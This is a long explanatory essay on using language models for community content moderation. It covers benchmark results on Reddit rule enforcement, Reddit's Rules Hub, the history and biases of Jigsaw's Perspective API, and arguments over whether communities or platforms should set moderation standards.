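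Scores varied a lot with the type of rule. GPT-5.2 scored 69% for civility, 66% for language and 63% for self-promotion, but only 47% for rules that require evidence, 44% for relevance and 43% for low effort. The last three scores are lower than that of the program that always answers "No rules broken". Kachwala and colleagues suggest that models learn universal standards in training but not local ones. This is plausible, but their check gives it limited support. Across the models they tested, accuracy on a type of rule was only weakly correlated with how many subreddits had such a rule, and the correlation was significant for just one model size. Another explanation is that an insult is explicit in the comment's text, while "low effort" is a matter of degree, and people disagree about how little effort breaks the rule.

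More context helped surprisingly little. GPT-5.2 scored 55.0% with only the comment and the rules, and 57.6% with the conversation, the post and any images as well. Giving it more time to reason made no significant difference.

### How good is PluRule's ground truth?

To build PluRule, Kachwala and colleagues started from about ten million public comments by moderators. Software compared each comment with the subreddit's rules and kept the close matches, and a language model then checked that the moderator was announcing a violation and not just discussing the rule. Three researchers checked 100 results by hand and found 96 were right. PluRule is therefore a reliable record of which rule a moderator cited, but it can't show whether a second moderator would have cited the same rule, or any rule at all.

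We are less certain about the compliant comments, because we know only that no moderator replied to them. Missed violations are especially likely here, since both comments come from the same discussion and people often answer one insult with another.

However, missed violations can't explain most of the low score. The supposedly compliant comments make up only half of the test, so if 20% of them were really violations, a perfect judge would still score 90%. A perfect judge would score 58% only if 84% of them were violations.

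Inconsistent moderators could further lower the highest score a model can reach. In the r/ChangeMyView pilot, moderators disagreed with the recorded decision in 26% of cases. A moderator who disagreed that often would score about 74% on a test like PluRule, and less if they also had to name the rule. The pilot deliberately included unusual cases, so this is only a rough guide. Without scores from human moderators on the same questions, we don't know how much of the gap between 58% and 100% a better model could close.

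PluRule also leaves out comments that moderators removed without an explanation, which are often the most serious. The remaining violations are probably milder and harder to spot than those in an ordinary moderation queue. The moderators' comments date from 2005 to early 2023, but the rules are those of November 2025. A comment from 2015 might break a rule that was written later, and a model that applied the rules correctly would then be marked wrong. The Lemmy logs used for ModQ don't have this problem.

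GPT-5.2 is no longer one of the strongest models. Newer ones may well do better, particularly at distinguishing similar rules, but no model can infer from a conversation whether a moderator happened to read it.

### When the rules allow insults

r/RoastMe needs a model that will leave a cruel joke alone because the rules permit it. Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, tested whether models can do this. They invented rules for four settings and had more than 20 models judge 2,000 texts under each set. Anything that the rules didn't forbid was allowed. The rules for a shopping site banned all insults, while those for a live esports chat banned insults about gender and some kinds of hate and discrimination, but allowed other trash talk.

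Models generally did worst on the esports chat. GPT-4.1's flags were correct 72% of the time under the shopping site's rules, but only 51% of the time under the esports rules. Dong and colleagues conclude that models' safety training can override a rule that permits offensive language.

That may be true, but the share of correct flags would fall under permissive rules anyway. Suppose a model catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 20% of everything else. If half the comments are violations, 80% of its flags will be correct. If only a fifth are violations, 50% will be, although the model is no better or worse at telling violations from other comments. General insults were by far the most common offence in the data, so allowing them must have removed a large number of violations. It would be more informative to count how often a model flags the same insult when the rules ban it and when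 they allow it.

A model can also misjudge a community by failing to recognise what its members like. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could tell high-scoring comments from lower-scoring ones, using 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, half from the top 5% by score and half from the bottom 70%. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best prompted model, GPT-4o, reached 0.62 when given the subreddit's description and the comment being replied to. A much smaller model trained on the subreddits' votes reached 0.71 with the same information.

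With a simple prompt, the models rejected more than 80% of the popular comments. In the mistakes that the researchers read, GPT-4o tended to rate long, careful comments higher and to mark down swearing and the in-jokes that gaming communities enjoyed. The prompt may explain part of the 80%. It asked whether a comment was in the top 5%, but half of the test comments were, so a model that took the figure literally would reject far too many. The votes also date from 2016 and 2017, and a comment with few upvotes usually breaks no rule. Still, a moderator who relied on such a model to pick out good contributions would probably favour the model's standard of quality over the community's.

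### Past decisions as guidance

New moderators learn what "low effort" means in their community largely by seeing what other moderators remove. A developer can give a model similar help by finding past comments that resemble the one being judged and adding them to the prompt, along with the moderators' decision on each.

Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tried this on PluRule in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*. Their two models, Jev and Laya, return a choice with a probability instead of a written answer. For each comment, the researchers looked up the five most similar comments from the same subreddit.

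| Model and test | Rules only | Rules and past decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, six largest communities | 52.7% | 65.1% |
| Jev, full test set | 48.4% | 53.6% |
| Laya, six largest communities | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| Laya, full test set | 35.8% | 37.1% |

In the six largest communities, which included r/ChangeMyView and r/excel, Jev identified the broken rule in 62% of violations, up from 37%, and cleared about as many compliant comments as before. The gain on the full test set was smaller, partly because many test pairs came from subreddits with no past decisions to look up. Given how Kachwala and colleagues divided their data, about 40% of the pairs must come from subreddits that had only one recorded violation. Laya hardly benefited, so having relevant examples does not guarantee that a model can use them.

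Neither model clearly beat GPT-5.2 on the full test set. Jev reached 58.3% in a version where its answers were limited to the rules in the past decisions it was given, but it then identified only 27% of violations because "No rules broken" was often the only answer available.

Past removals can also reveal criteria that nobody wrote down. To build their tables of words and phrases, Kim and colleagues trained a model for each subreddit on comments split at random into two parts. The model scored each part separately and learned to predict from the two scores together whether moderators had removed the whole comment. Because it had learned to score fragments, the researchers could then give it a single phrase and measure how strongly that phrase predicted removal.

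In r/fantasyfootball, "should I use" and "thinking about starting" had unusually high scores. The subreddit doesn't allow separate threads about a member's own team, and people presumably use these phrases to ask for advice about theirs. In r/Games, the names of some games and companies scored highly. When the researchers read the comments, they found that moderators had often removed criticism of game companies. An outsider would be unlikely to guess this from rules about civility or low-quality comments.

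These results help explain why written rules may not be enough. ChatGPT predicted removals with an F1 of 0.70 when the prompt named the subreddit and 0.68 when the prompt contained the official rules. A model trained on each subreddit's own removals scored 0.81. The rules helped in some subreddits, such as r/fantasyfootball, where they raised ChatGPT's F1 from 0.32 to 0.48, but the trained model scored 0.82 there.

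The comparison is not quite fair to the rules, because one prompt asked whether moderators would delete the comment and the other asked whether the rules prohibited it. Moderators often leave up comments that the rules prohibit, so a model could answer the second question correctly and still predict removals badly.

Classifiers that learn from past removals can also go wrong, by removing harmless comments that mention moderators. Kim and colleagues had chatbots write 50 harmless comments containing the word "mod", short for moderator, and ran 60 of their classifiers on them. Sixteen of the classifiers would have removed all 50. In 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the data that contained the word. The data exaggerates how strict they were, because half of its comments were removals, compared with about 5% on Reddit. A 90% removal rate in the data corresponds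 to about a third of such comments in practice. But a classifier trained on the data would learn the inflated rate, and so treat mentioning a moderator as close to an offence.

A table of phrases at least lets the moderators notice this bias and decide whether they want it. Past decisions in a prompt can carry the same bias, and Mazzoni and Failla warn that these decisions may reproduce old inconsistencies. A moderator can read the five examples behind a particular verdict, but would have to check many verdicts before noticing a pattern.

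### Reddit's Rules Hub

Rules Hub makes policy prompts available to moderators who have never trained a model. Reddit says, in an announcement quoted by Social Media Today, that moderators can "choose which rules should be automatically enforced". A community could therefore automate enforcement of its civility rule and leave its relevance rule to human moderators, which would fit the pattern in PluRule. PluRule's scores don't show how accurate Rules Hub is, though, because Reddit may use a different model and moderators can reword a rule after seeing what it catches.

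Horne reports that Reddit began the release with newly created communities and expected to extend it later in 2026. New communities are a sensible place to start because they have few unwritten norms and no past decisions to learn from, so their written rules cover most of what a model could know about them. An older community such as r/fantasyfootball has years of custom that its rules barely mention.

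Some moderators of established communities are sceptical. The design company ZURB reports that one wrote on r/modnews, where Reddit announces its moderation tools, that "Automod is load bearing" and that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules. One complaint doesn't show what moderators in general think, but it is consistent with Reddit's own caution about larger communities.

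PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in March that Reddit's Post Guidance can now warn people before they post a link that breaks a community's rules, and that moderators now get AI-suggested reasons for a removal. A mistaken warning does less harm than a mistaken removal, because the writer can still object or rephrase.

Moderators who would rather use their own model may find that harder. The Next Web reports that Reddit is restricting outside access to its data and moving third-party tools onto its own developer platform, and that Reddit expects all trusted automation to run there eventually. A community that wanted to give its rules to gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, would presumably have to do so under conditions Reddit sets.

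### Can a prompt replace deliberation?

Neumann and colleagues argue that a policy prompt can't do what a team of moderators does, however accurate the model becomes. Moderators discuss hard cases, hear appeals, and revise the rules as the community changes. If a model takes over the cases, moderators have fewer chances to do this, and they gradually lose the knowledge of the community that made their judgement valuable.

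Moderators may also rewrite the rules until the model follows them properly, so that the guidelines come to reflect what a model can follow rather than what members expect of one another. Some may keep the prompt secret to stop people from getting around it, and members would then be unable to read the rules the model actually applies.

Neumann and colleagues also doubt that a community would really be in control. Models usually give priority to their developer's instructions, then to those of the business using them, then to anyone else's. r/RoastMe's moderators could write that insults are welcome, but an instruction from the developer or the business might override theirs. Since a model can't take responsibility for a removal, Neumann and colleagues conclude that it should only assist people, and that members should be able to appeal.

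Their paper is a short argument with no experiment, so the loss of expertise is a prediction. The objection is also far stronger when a model takes over decisions people used to make than when it replaces AutoModerator, which doesn't deliberate either. AutoModerator removed a comment for containing "entrenched", and a language model given the rule in words would be much less likely to make that mistake.

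Policy prompts can save moderators time. Communities with more than 100,000 subscribers often have ten moderators or fewer, who can't discuss every reported comment. If a model handles the obvious ones, the moderators have more time for the rest. Members also benefit, because they can read and argue with a rule in plain language more easily than with a list of letter patterns or a trained classifier. If the model's output includes the rule it applied, the comment's writer has something specific to appeal against.

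A policy prompt might lead moderators to deliberate more. Suppose a team drafts a rule against low-effort comments and has a model apply it to last month's posts. If two moderators disagree about which posts it should have flagged, they have learned that they meant different things by "low effort", which they may not have noticed in years of moderating together.

Moderators would still have to review the model's results, however, and people tend to trust AI outputs. The Next Web mentions research from the Wharton business school in which people accepted them 80% of the time. If moderators approved a model's flags that readily, their review would add little, and the logs would show agreement that the moderators hadn't really reached. To prevent this, a team could regularly judge a sample of comments together before seeing which ones the model flagged. The sample should include unflagged comments,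 because moderators who only review flags won't see the violations the model missed.

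## Keeping one group's standard from being applied to everyone

Moderators who write a policy prompt for their own community know whose rules the model is applying, but people who come across its labels elsewhere may not. They could then use labels that made sense in one community to restrict what people say in another, without anyone having argued that the same rules should apply there.

### How a label loses its origin

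Calling something "toxic" leaves out who is at risk. Chocolate is toxic to dogs, but people can eat a good deal of it. Similarly, if seven of ten crowdworkers find a comment rude, the merged label is "toxic", which sounds like a fact about the comment. Someone who runs a different forum then has no obvious reason to ask whether the label applies there.

New labels are expensive, so developers reuse old ones. They train a classifier on the crowdworkers' answers and offer it to other sites, and researchers use its scores to label more comments. A later classifier will do well on those comments if it agrees with the earlier one, including on its mistakes. If nobody checks whether the crowdworkers' standard is universal, it can end up being applied to everyone, even if no one believes it is.

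### What Perspective's scores meant

This happened on a large scale with Perspective API, the toxicity scorer that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017 and will close on 31 December 2026. According to Rieder and Skop's *The fabrics of machine moderation* (2021), the project grew out of a meeting with women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. A website sends Perspective a piece of text and receives a score between 0 and 1.

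To train the main model, Jigsaw had at least ten crowdworkers rate each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", then merged their ratings into one label. The workers saw each comment without the surrounding conversation. Some of the comments came from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Binns and colleagues report that 56% of the workers who rated the public Wikipedia collection said they were men and 29% said they were women. Jigsaw did not document who its other annotators were.

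Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that the workers applied a looser definition of toxicity than the one Jigsaw gave its users. The public definition required a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave a discussion. The workers' instructions required only one of the two, so a rude joke that would drive nobody away could still count as toxic. The public definition also treats "people" as if they all reacted alike. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on social media, so such posts evidently hold some readers' attention.

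Jigsaw described the score as the likelihood that "a reader" would perceive the comment as toxic, but didn't specify which reader. We also can't take a score of 0.7 to mean that 70% of readers would object, because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose 70% of the comments scoring 0.7 in such a dataset are toxic. In a forum where only 5% of comments are toxic, the odds of 7 to 3 shrink by a factor of 19, so only about 11% of the comments scoring 0.7 would be toxic. Researchers have nevertheless used 0.7 as the cutoff for calling a text toxic.

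### How far the scores spread

At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and its users included the *New York Times* and Vox Media. It was free, and a small site could adopt it without training a model. For example, a plugin for the forum software Discourse sends posts to Perspective and warns people before they submit a post that Perspective scores as toxic. The forum's owner can also have the plugin check private sections and old posts.

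Jigsaw also built models from 16 million comments that the *New York Times* had moderated since 2007. One of them predicts whether the newspaper's moderators would reject a comment. Rieder and Skop's interviewees told them that other news outlets use it to promote high-quality discussion, so those outlets partly enforce the *Times*'s idea of quality. That idea wasn't especially precise. A former *Times* editor recalled that most rejected comments had received a single tag, "inflammatory", and that the team would have used finer distinctions if it had known the tags would become training data.

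Perspective later influenced chatbots too. Its engineering manager told Tech Brew that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to evaluate their models' output and to remove harmful text from training data (*How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, 2023).

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 research papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 83 compared it with other systems and 18 critiqued it. The remaining 140 relied on it as a measuring tool: 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training text for language models.

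Toxicity scores can be compared over time only if the tool that produces them stays the same. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that Jigsaw appeared to have updated Perspective without formally telling its users. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a popular collection of text for testing language models, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. This reduced the number labelled toxic by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark. The newer scores may have been better, but anyone who compared a model tested before the update with one tested afterwards could have mistaken a change in Perspective for an improvement in the models.

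The other main problem Hartmann and colleagues identify is circularity. Perspective flags affectionate uses of reclaimed slurs too often. If a developer filters training text with it, the text contains fewer of these uses, and the language model may learn to avoid the words. If the developer then scores the model's output with Perspective, this avoidance counts as a success. Asking queer readers to judge the output might have exposed the problem, but Perspective can't, because it makes the same error when scoring as when filtering.

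Hartmann and colleagues haven't measured the size of this effect. They base their argument for it on what the papers did and on earlier findings of bias. They also acknowledge that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about it, so closed competitors could be worse.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes Perspective's closure to falling demand for a standalone tool and offers no help with moving to another. After December nobody will be able to rerun an old Perspective measurement, so Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text. The crowdworkers' standard will partly survive anyway, because Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released. OpenAI's free moderation tool has a fixed list of thirteen categories, and OpenAI can change the model behind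 the tool's default name. Models that take a policy prompt let each community supply its own definition, but few people record which wording produced which label.

### What would keep a label local

The most basic safeguard is to record whose judgement a label reflects, and where and when it was made. Without that record, outsiders who measure a bias can't explain it. Studies have found that Jigsaw's Perspective overrates the toxicity of African American English. The cause could be the choice of annotators, their instructions or the comments Jigsaw selected, and each would need a different remedy. But documentation alone doesn't prevent misuse. Jigsaw published its definition of toxicity, and researchers still used the score to measure hate speech and political incivility, often without mentioning that these differ from toxicity as Jigsaw defined it.

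Developers should also report errors separately for each group, defined either by whom the comments are about or by whose judgements the model should match. Jigsaw grouped comments by whom they were about after early versions of its model scored sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. It listed 51 identity terms, tested the model on harmless and toxic sentences containing them, and added to its training data harmless Wikipedia articles that used them. This worked well for the listed terms, but Rieder and Skop note that the list left out markers of social class. Binns and colleagues instead grouped the people whose judgements the model should match, comparing men and women. A model could pass Jigsaw's test and still disagree with most gay readers about which jokes are acceptable.

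A community that wants to adopt an existing classifier should first test it on its own comments. When researchers compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with people's judgements of incivility, no cutoff gave an F1 above 0.33, so a site using the tool for that purpose could not have fixed the problem by making it stricter or more lenient.

Such a test can be small, but the choice of comments matters. If 5% of comments are violations, a random sample of 200 will contain only about ten, which is too few to show what the classifier gets wrong. Asking members about 100 comments the classifier would remove would be more useful. If they would keep 40 of them, the true share of mistaken removals is probably between 30% and 50%, and most communities would want to reject or retrain the tool. A second sample, from just below the cutoff, would help find violations the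 classifier misses.

People can handle the comments that software is likely to get wrong. Jigsaw itself advised against fully automated moderation, and Coral, a commenting system that about 50 publishers used, combined Perspective's scores with human moderators. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues found that the spread of predicted labels is a good guide to which comments annotators will disagree about. But this safeguard misses errors that the annotators share. Ten crowdworkers who have never heard of r/RoastMe might all call the joke about Betuel's teeth toxic. A model trained on their labels would then be confident, and the joke would not be sent to a moderator. To catch these errors, moderators also have to check some of the model's confident decisions.

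There is less evidence for appeals. Rieder and Skop mention redress only as a question that designers should ask. In Alipour and colleagues' logs, human moderators restored many comments that bots had removed, which suggests that reviewing removals is worthwhile, but those reviews did not necessarily begin with a complaint. An appeal also needs a judge who knows the community and does not simply rerun the same model. In some cases, nobody is in a position to appeal. A person who abandons a comment after seeing a warning has had nothing removed, and the author of a tweet that a developer filtered out of training data will never find out.

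Finally, labels need replacing as norms change. Binns and colleagues observe that even in a community where everyone agrees, a classifier restricts future speech according to what people found acceptable in the past. Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective, since slurs and coded insults change, but it should have let users stay on a particular version and published a list of the changes, and it did neither. EleutherAI, a research group that maintains widely used tests for language models, gives each test a version number, which contributors raise whenever a change would make new results incomparable with old ones. Developers of moderation tools could do the same and keep the old version available.

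### A label written out in full

An ordinary dataset might record only "no violation" for the joke about Rob Allam's face. The table shows what a fuller label could look like, using invented answers.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Comment | The joke that Allam's face says ISIS but his shirt says Forever 21 |
| Context shown | His photograph with the sign, the other replies and r/RoastMe's rules |
| Question to members | "Does this comment break r/RoastMe's norms?" |
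| Who answered | 25 members, drawn at random from everyone who commented in the past three months |
| Members' answers | 7 violation, 15 no violation, 3 unsure |
| Members of Middle Eastern descent | 2 violation, 2 no violation |
| Question to the target group | "Does this comment demean people of Middle Eastern descent?" |
| Who answered | 10 people of Middle Eastern descent who don't use r/RoastMe |
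| Target group's answers | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Moderators' decision | Left up |
| Date and rules | November 2026, under the rules in force that month |
| Suitable use | Predicting what r/RoastMe's members consider a violation |
| Unsuitable use | Judging comments elsewhere, or deciding whether a joke harms its target group |
| Review | After one year, or sooner if the rules change |

A developer could shorten this to "no violation by the standard of r/RoastMe's members, November 2026" without losing much that matters to r/RoastMe. Somebody building a filter for a school's website would see that the label is not meant for them and that six of ten outsiders from the target group found the joke demeaning, though ten people are too few to establish what the group as a whole thinks.

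Collecting all this would take far more work than recording a single click, so a developer might do it only for a sample of disputed comments and record the source and date for the rest. It could also compromise privacy. The sample had only four members of Middle Eastern descent, so somebody might work out who they were and how they answered. Hartmann and colleagues recognise that the documentation they want would mean holding more personal data about people who already face abuse. A developer could publish figures for small groups only after combining many comments.

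### Should each community set its own standard?

Documentation shows whose standard a model applies, but not whose it ought to apply. Many people would answer that each community should set its own, for a reason like this:

1. The people affected by a norm should decide what it is.
2. The people affected by a community's norms are its members.
3. Therefore a community's members should decide its norms.

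There are good reasons not to apply one group's standard to everyone. Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Virtues of Moderation*, argues that local moderators know what their members regard as off-topic, and that separate communities let people with different ideologies agree to disagree. He writes that a celebrity gossip site and a forum for patients do and should have different policies. Small communities also find it easier to maintain norms by unspoken agreement.

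The second premise is false for some communities, though. On the subreddit r/creepshots, people posted sexualised photographs they had secretly taken of women in public. The women were affected more than anyone, but they weren't members and probably didn't know the photographs were there. After the Boston Marathon bombing, Reddit users wrongly identified a missing student as one of the bombers and caused his family great distress. Grimmelmann thinks the features that help Reddit's communities cooperate, such as strong local groups and pseudonyms, can also make them dangerous to outsiders.

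We could repair the argument by giving affected outsiders a vote, but nearly anyone can claim to be affected. A stranger who dislikes the idea of r/RoastMe is affected, in a way, by learning that it exists. Few people would give this stranger a vote, but a woman in one of the photographs surely has a claim to one. The difference seems to be that using her photograph wrongs her, while the stranger merely disapproves. But we need a view about what wrongs people before we can decide who gets a vote, so the community's members can't settle that question by voting among themselves.

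The first premise also leaves open how the affected people should decide. In the hypothetical community of 100, the majority outvotes the target group, most of whom object to the comment. If people should have a say because a norm affects them, then plausibly those it affects more should have a greater say. That supports giving the target group extra seats on a jury, or a veto over some decisions, instead of counting every member equally.

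Even a fair procedure can produce an unjust norm. For example, a forum's members might agree unanimously to treat newcomers from a certain country with contempt. A defender of local rule can reasonably answer that a group may have the right to decide even when it decides badly, just as voters may have the right to elect a bad mayor. But that right has limits, and voters' right to choose a mayor doesn't include choosing one who will imprison their neighbours without trial.

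### A platform-wide minimum

The usual reply to these objections is to let communities set their own norms above a minimum that the platform enforces everywhere. The minimum would protect outsiders and outvoted members from the worst treatment while still allowing the jokes on r/RoastMe. American courts reached a similar compromise over obscenity.

A common norm isn't necessarily one that everybody should have to follow. Moderators of nearly all the largest subreddits enforce the eight macro norms that Park and colleagues used, which makes the set a candidate for the minimum. But one of the eight is against abusing *and criticising* moderators, and another is against attacks on Reddit or its subreddits. It isn't surprising that moderators agree about these two, and if a platform made them universal, members would find it harder to object to bad moderation anywhere. A universal ban on personal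 attacks would also close r/RoastMe.

A better minimum standard would protect people from treatment they haven't agreed to and can't easily escape. It would cover threats, publishing private addresses, and taking or sharing sexual photographs without consent. r/RoastMe could meet this standard because its users ask to be insulted, but r/creepshots couldn't because it shared sexualized photographs of women taken without their consent.

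Whoever writes and interprets the minimum will still have norms of their own. Rieder and Skop quote the scholar Sarah Roberts, who argues that platforms package American norms together with what suits American firms. Reddit's history gives some support to the point about firms' interests. In 2014 its chief executive compared the company to a government that uses its powers with restraint, and defended its refusal to ban questionable subreddits. At almost the same time, Reddit banned a subreddit that was sharing stolen nude photographs of celebrities. Grimmelmann recounts that the stated reason was that staff could not keep up with the copyright complaints, not that sharing the photographs was wrong. Reddit had earlier closed r/jailbait, which featured sexualised pictures of teenage girls, only after a CNN report and allegations that members were trading child pornography.

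These cases show that a company may choose its minimum for bad reasons, but having no minimum would not be neutral. When Reddit left r/creepshots alone, it let the photographers' standard prevail over that of the women in the photographs. Handing the decision to software would not avoid the problem. Sobel and Grimmelmann, in *No Mods, No Masters*, call the hope of a digital world free of human control a mirage. A platform can keep the minimum short, publish the reasons for it, and consult people outside both the company and the affected communities.

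The distinction also matters for how developers build classifiers. If a model learns the minimum and one community's own norms together, a "violation" could mean a breach of either, and another community that uses the model will have both applied to it. Two models, or one model with two separate outputs, would let the platform apply the minimum everywhere while each community uses its own norms for the rest.

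### Freedom to leave

The other reply is that people who dislike a community's norms can go elsewhere. Grimmelmann describes this as Reddit's main remedy. Anyone can create a subreddit, and the site invites dissatisfied members to do so and shape it as they like. If leaving is easy, those who stay have in some sense accepted the norms, and moderators who ignore their members risk losing them.

Grimmelmann's *Anarchy, Status Updates, and Utopia* explains why telling unhappy members to start their own community is often unsatisfying. In 2013 the moderators of r/politics, a subreddit with about three million readers, banned links to several sites, including *Mother Jones* and the *Huffington Post*. Some members objected, and one argued that it was unfair to tell them to start another subreddit when they had spent most of a decade building this one. Anyone could copy the software in a minute,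 but people valued the other three million readers. Each reader had a reason to stay as long as the others did, even if many would have preferred to move together.

When a community splits, each member of the smaller group also loses more than each member of the larger one. Suppose the 30 members of the target group leave the community of 100 and start their own. Each of them now has 29 other people to talk to instead of 99, a loss of 70, while each person who stays loses only 30. A member who leaves alone loses all 99. These unequal losses make the smaller group's threat to leave less persuasive.

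And leaving helps only if the new place has different norms. If both forums use the same toxicity scorer with the same cutoff, an affectionate slur removed from one will also be removed from the other. The spread of a single model can therefore weaken the freedom to leave, which people cite when they defend local rules. Leaving also does nothing for the women pictured on r/creepshots, who had never joined.

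Chen, Schmitt and colleagues (2021), in *A Pluralist Approach to Democratizing Online Discourse*, propose to make leaving much easier. Their design would store posts separately from moderation. Anyone could publish a "moderation stream", a list of what to hide or show, and each reader would choose which streams to follow. A member who disagreed with r/politics' moderators could then switch to another stream without losing the posts or the people. This would remove much of the difficulty that Grimmelmann describes, though most readers would probably keep the default stream.

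Letting readers choose a moderation stream would not protect people who are harmed when others see a post. Rieder and Skop make this point about Tune, a Jigsaw browser plugin that let readers choose how much toxicity to see. The content stays online for anyone who wants it. If someone posts a photograph taken secretly of a woman, hiding it on her own screen does little to protect her, so moderation streams would still need a minimum standard that applies to all of them.

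Members also need a way to change a community without leaving it. The economist Albert Hirschman called this "voice", as opposed to "exit", and *Effective Voice* (2020) applies his distinction to online communities. Elections for moderators, juries of members and appeals would give members more voice. They would help most where members have a lot to lose by leaving, as on r/politics.

The original argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that members have the strongest claim to decide a norm when it mostly affects people who chose to join, can object without being punished and could leave without losing much. r/RoastMe's rule about when a joke has become abuse comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. Members' claim weakens as more of the burden falls on outsiders, or on members who have nowhere comparable to go.

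### Local models without moral relativism

A developer can fit a model to one community's judgements without being a moral relativist, because predicting what people would say doesn't mean agreeing with them. Enforcing the prediction requires the moral view that these people should decide this question, but that view need not be relativist either. A doctor who thinks every competent adult has a right to refuse treatment may respect a patient's refusal of a blood transfusion while believing that the religious reason for it is mistaken. Similarly, someone who defers to r/RoastMe's members can believe that people everywhere have a right to run their own clubs within limits.

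The argument for local rule is hard to reconcile with relativism. Its first premise is about how *every* community should make its decisions, including one whose founder thinks that ordinary members deserve no say. A relativist who thought the founder's view was right for that community would have to give up the premise there. Someone who rejects relativism can keep the premise and also explain why it has exceptions. For example, they could train a model that perfectly predicted what r/creepshots' members would allow, and still support closing the subreddit.
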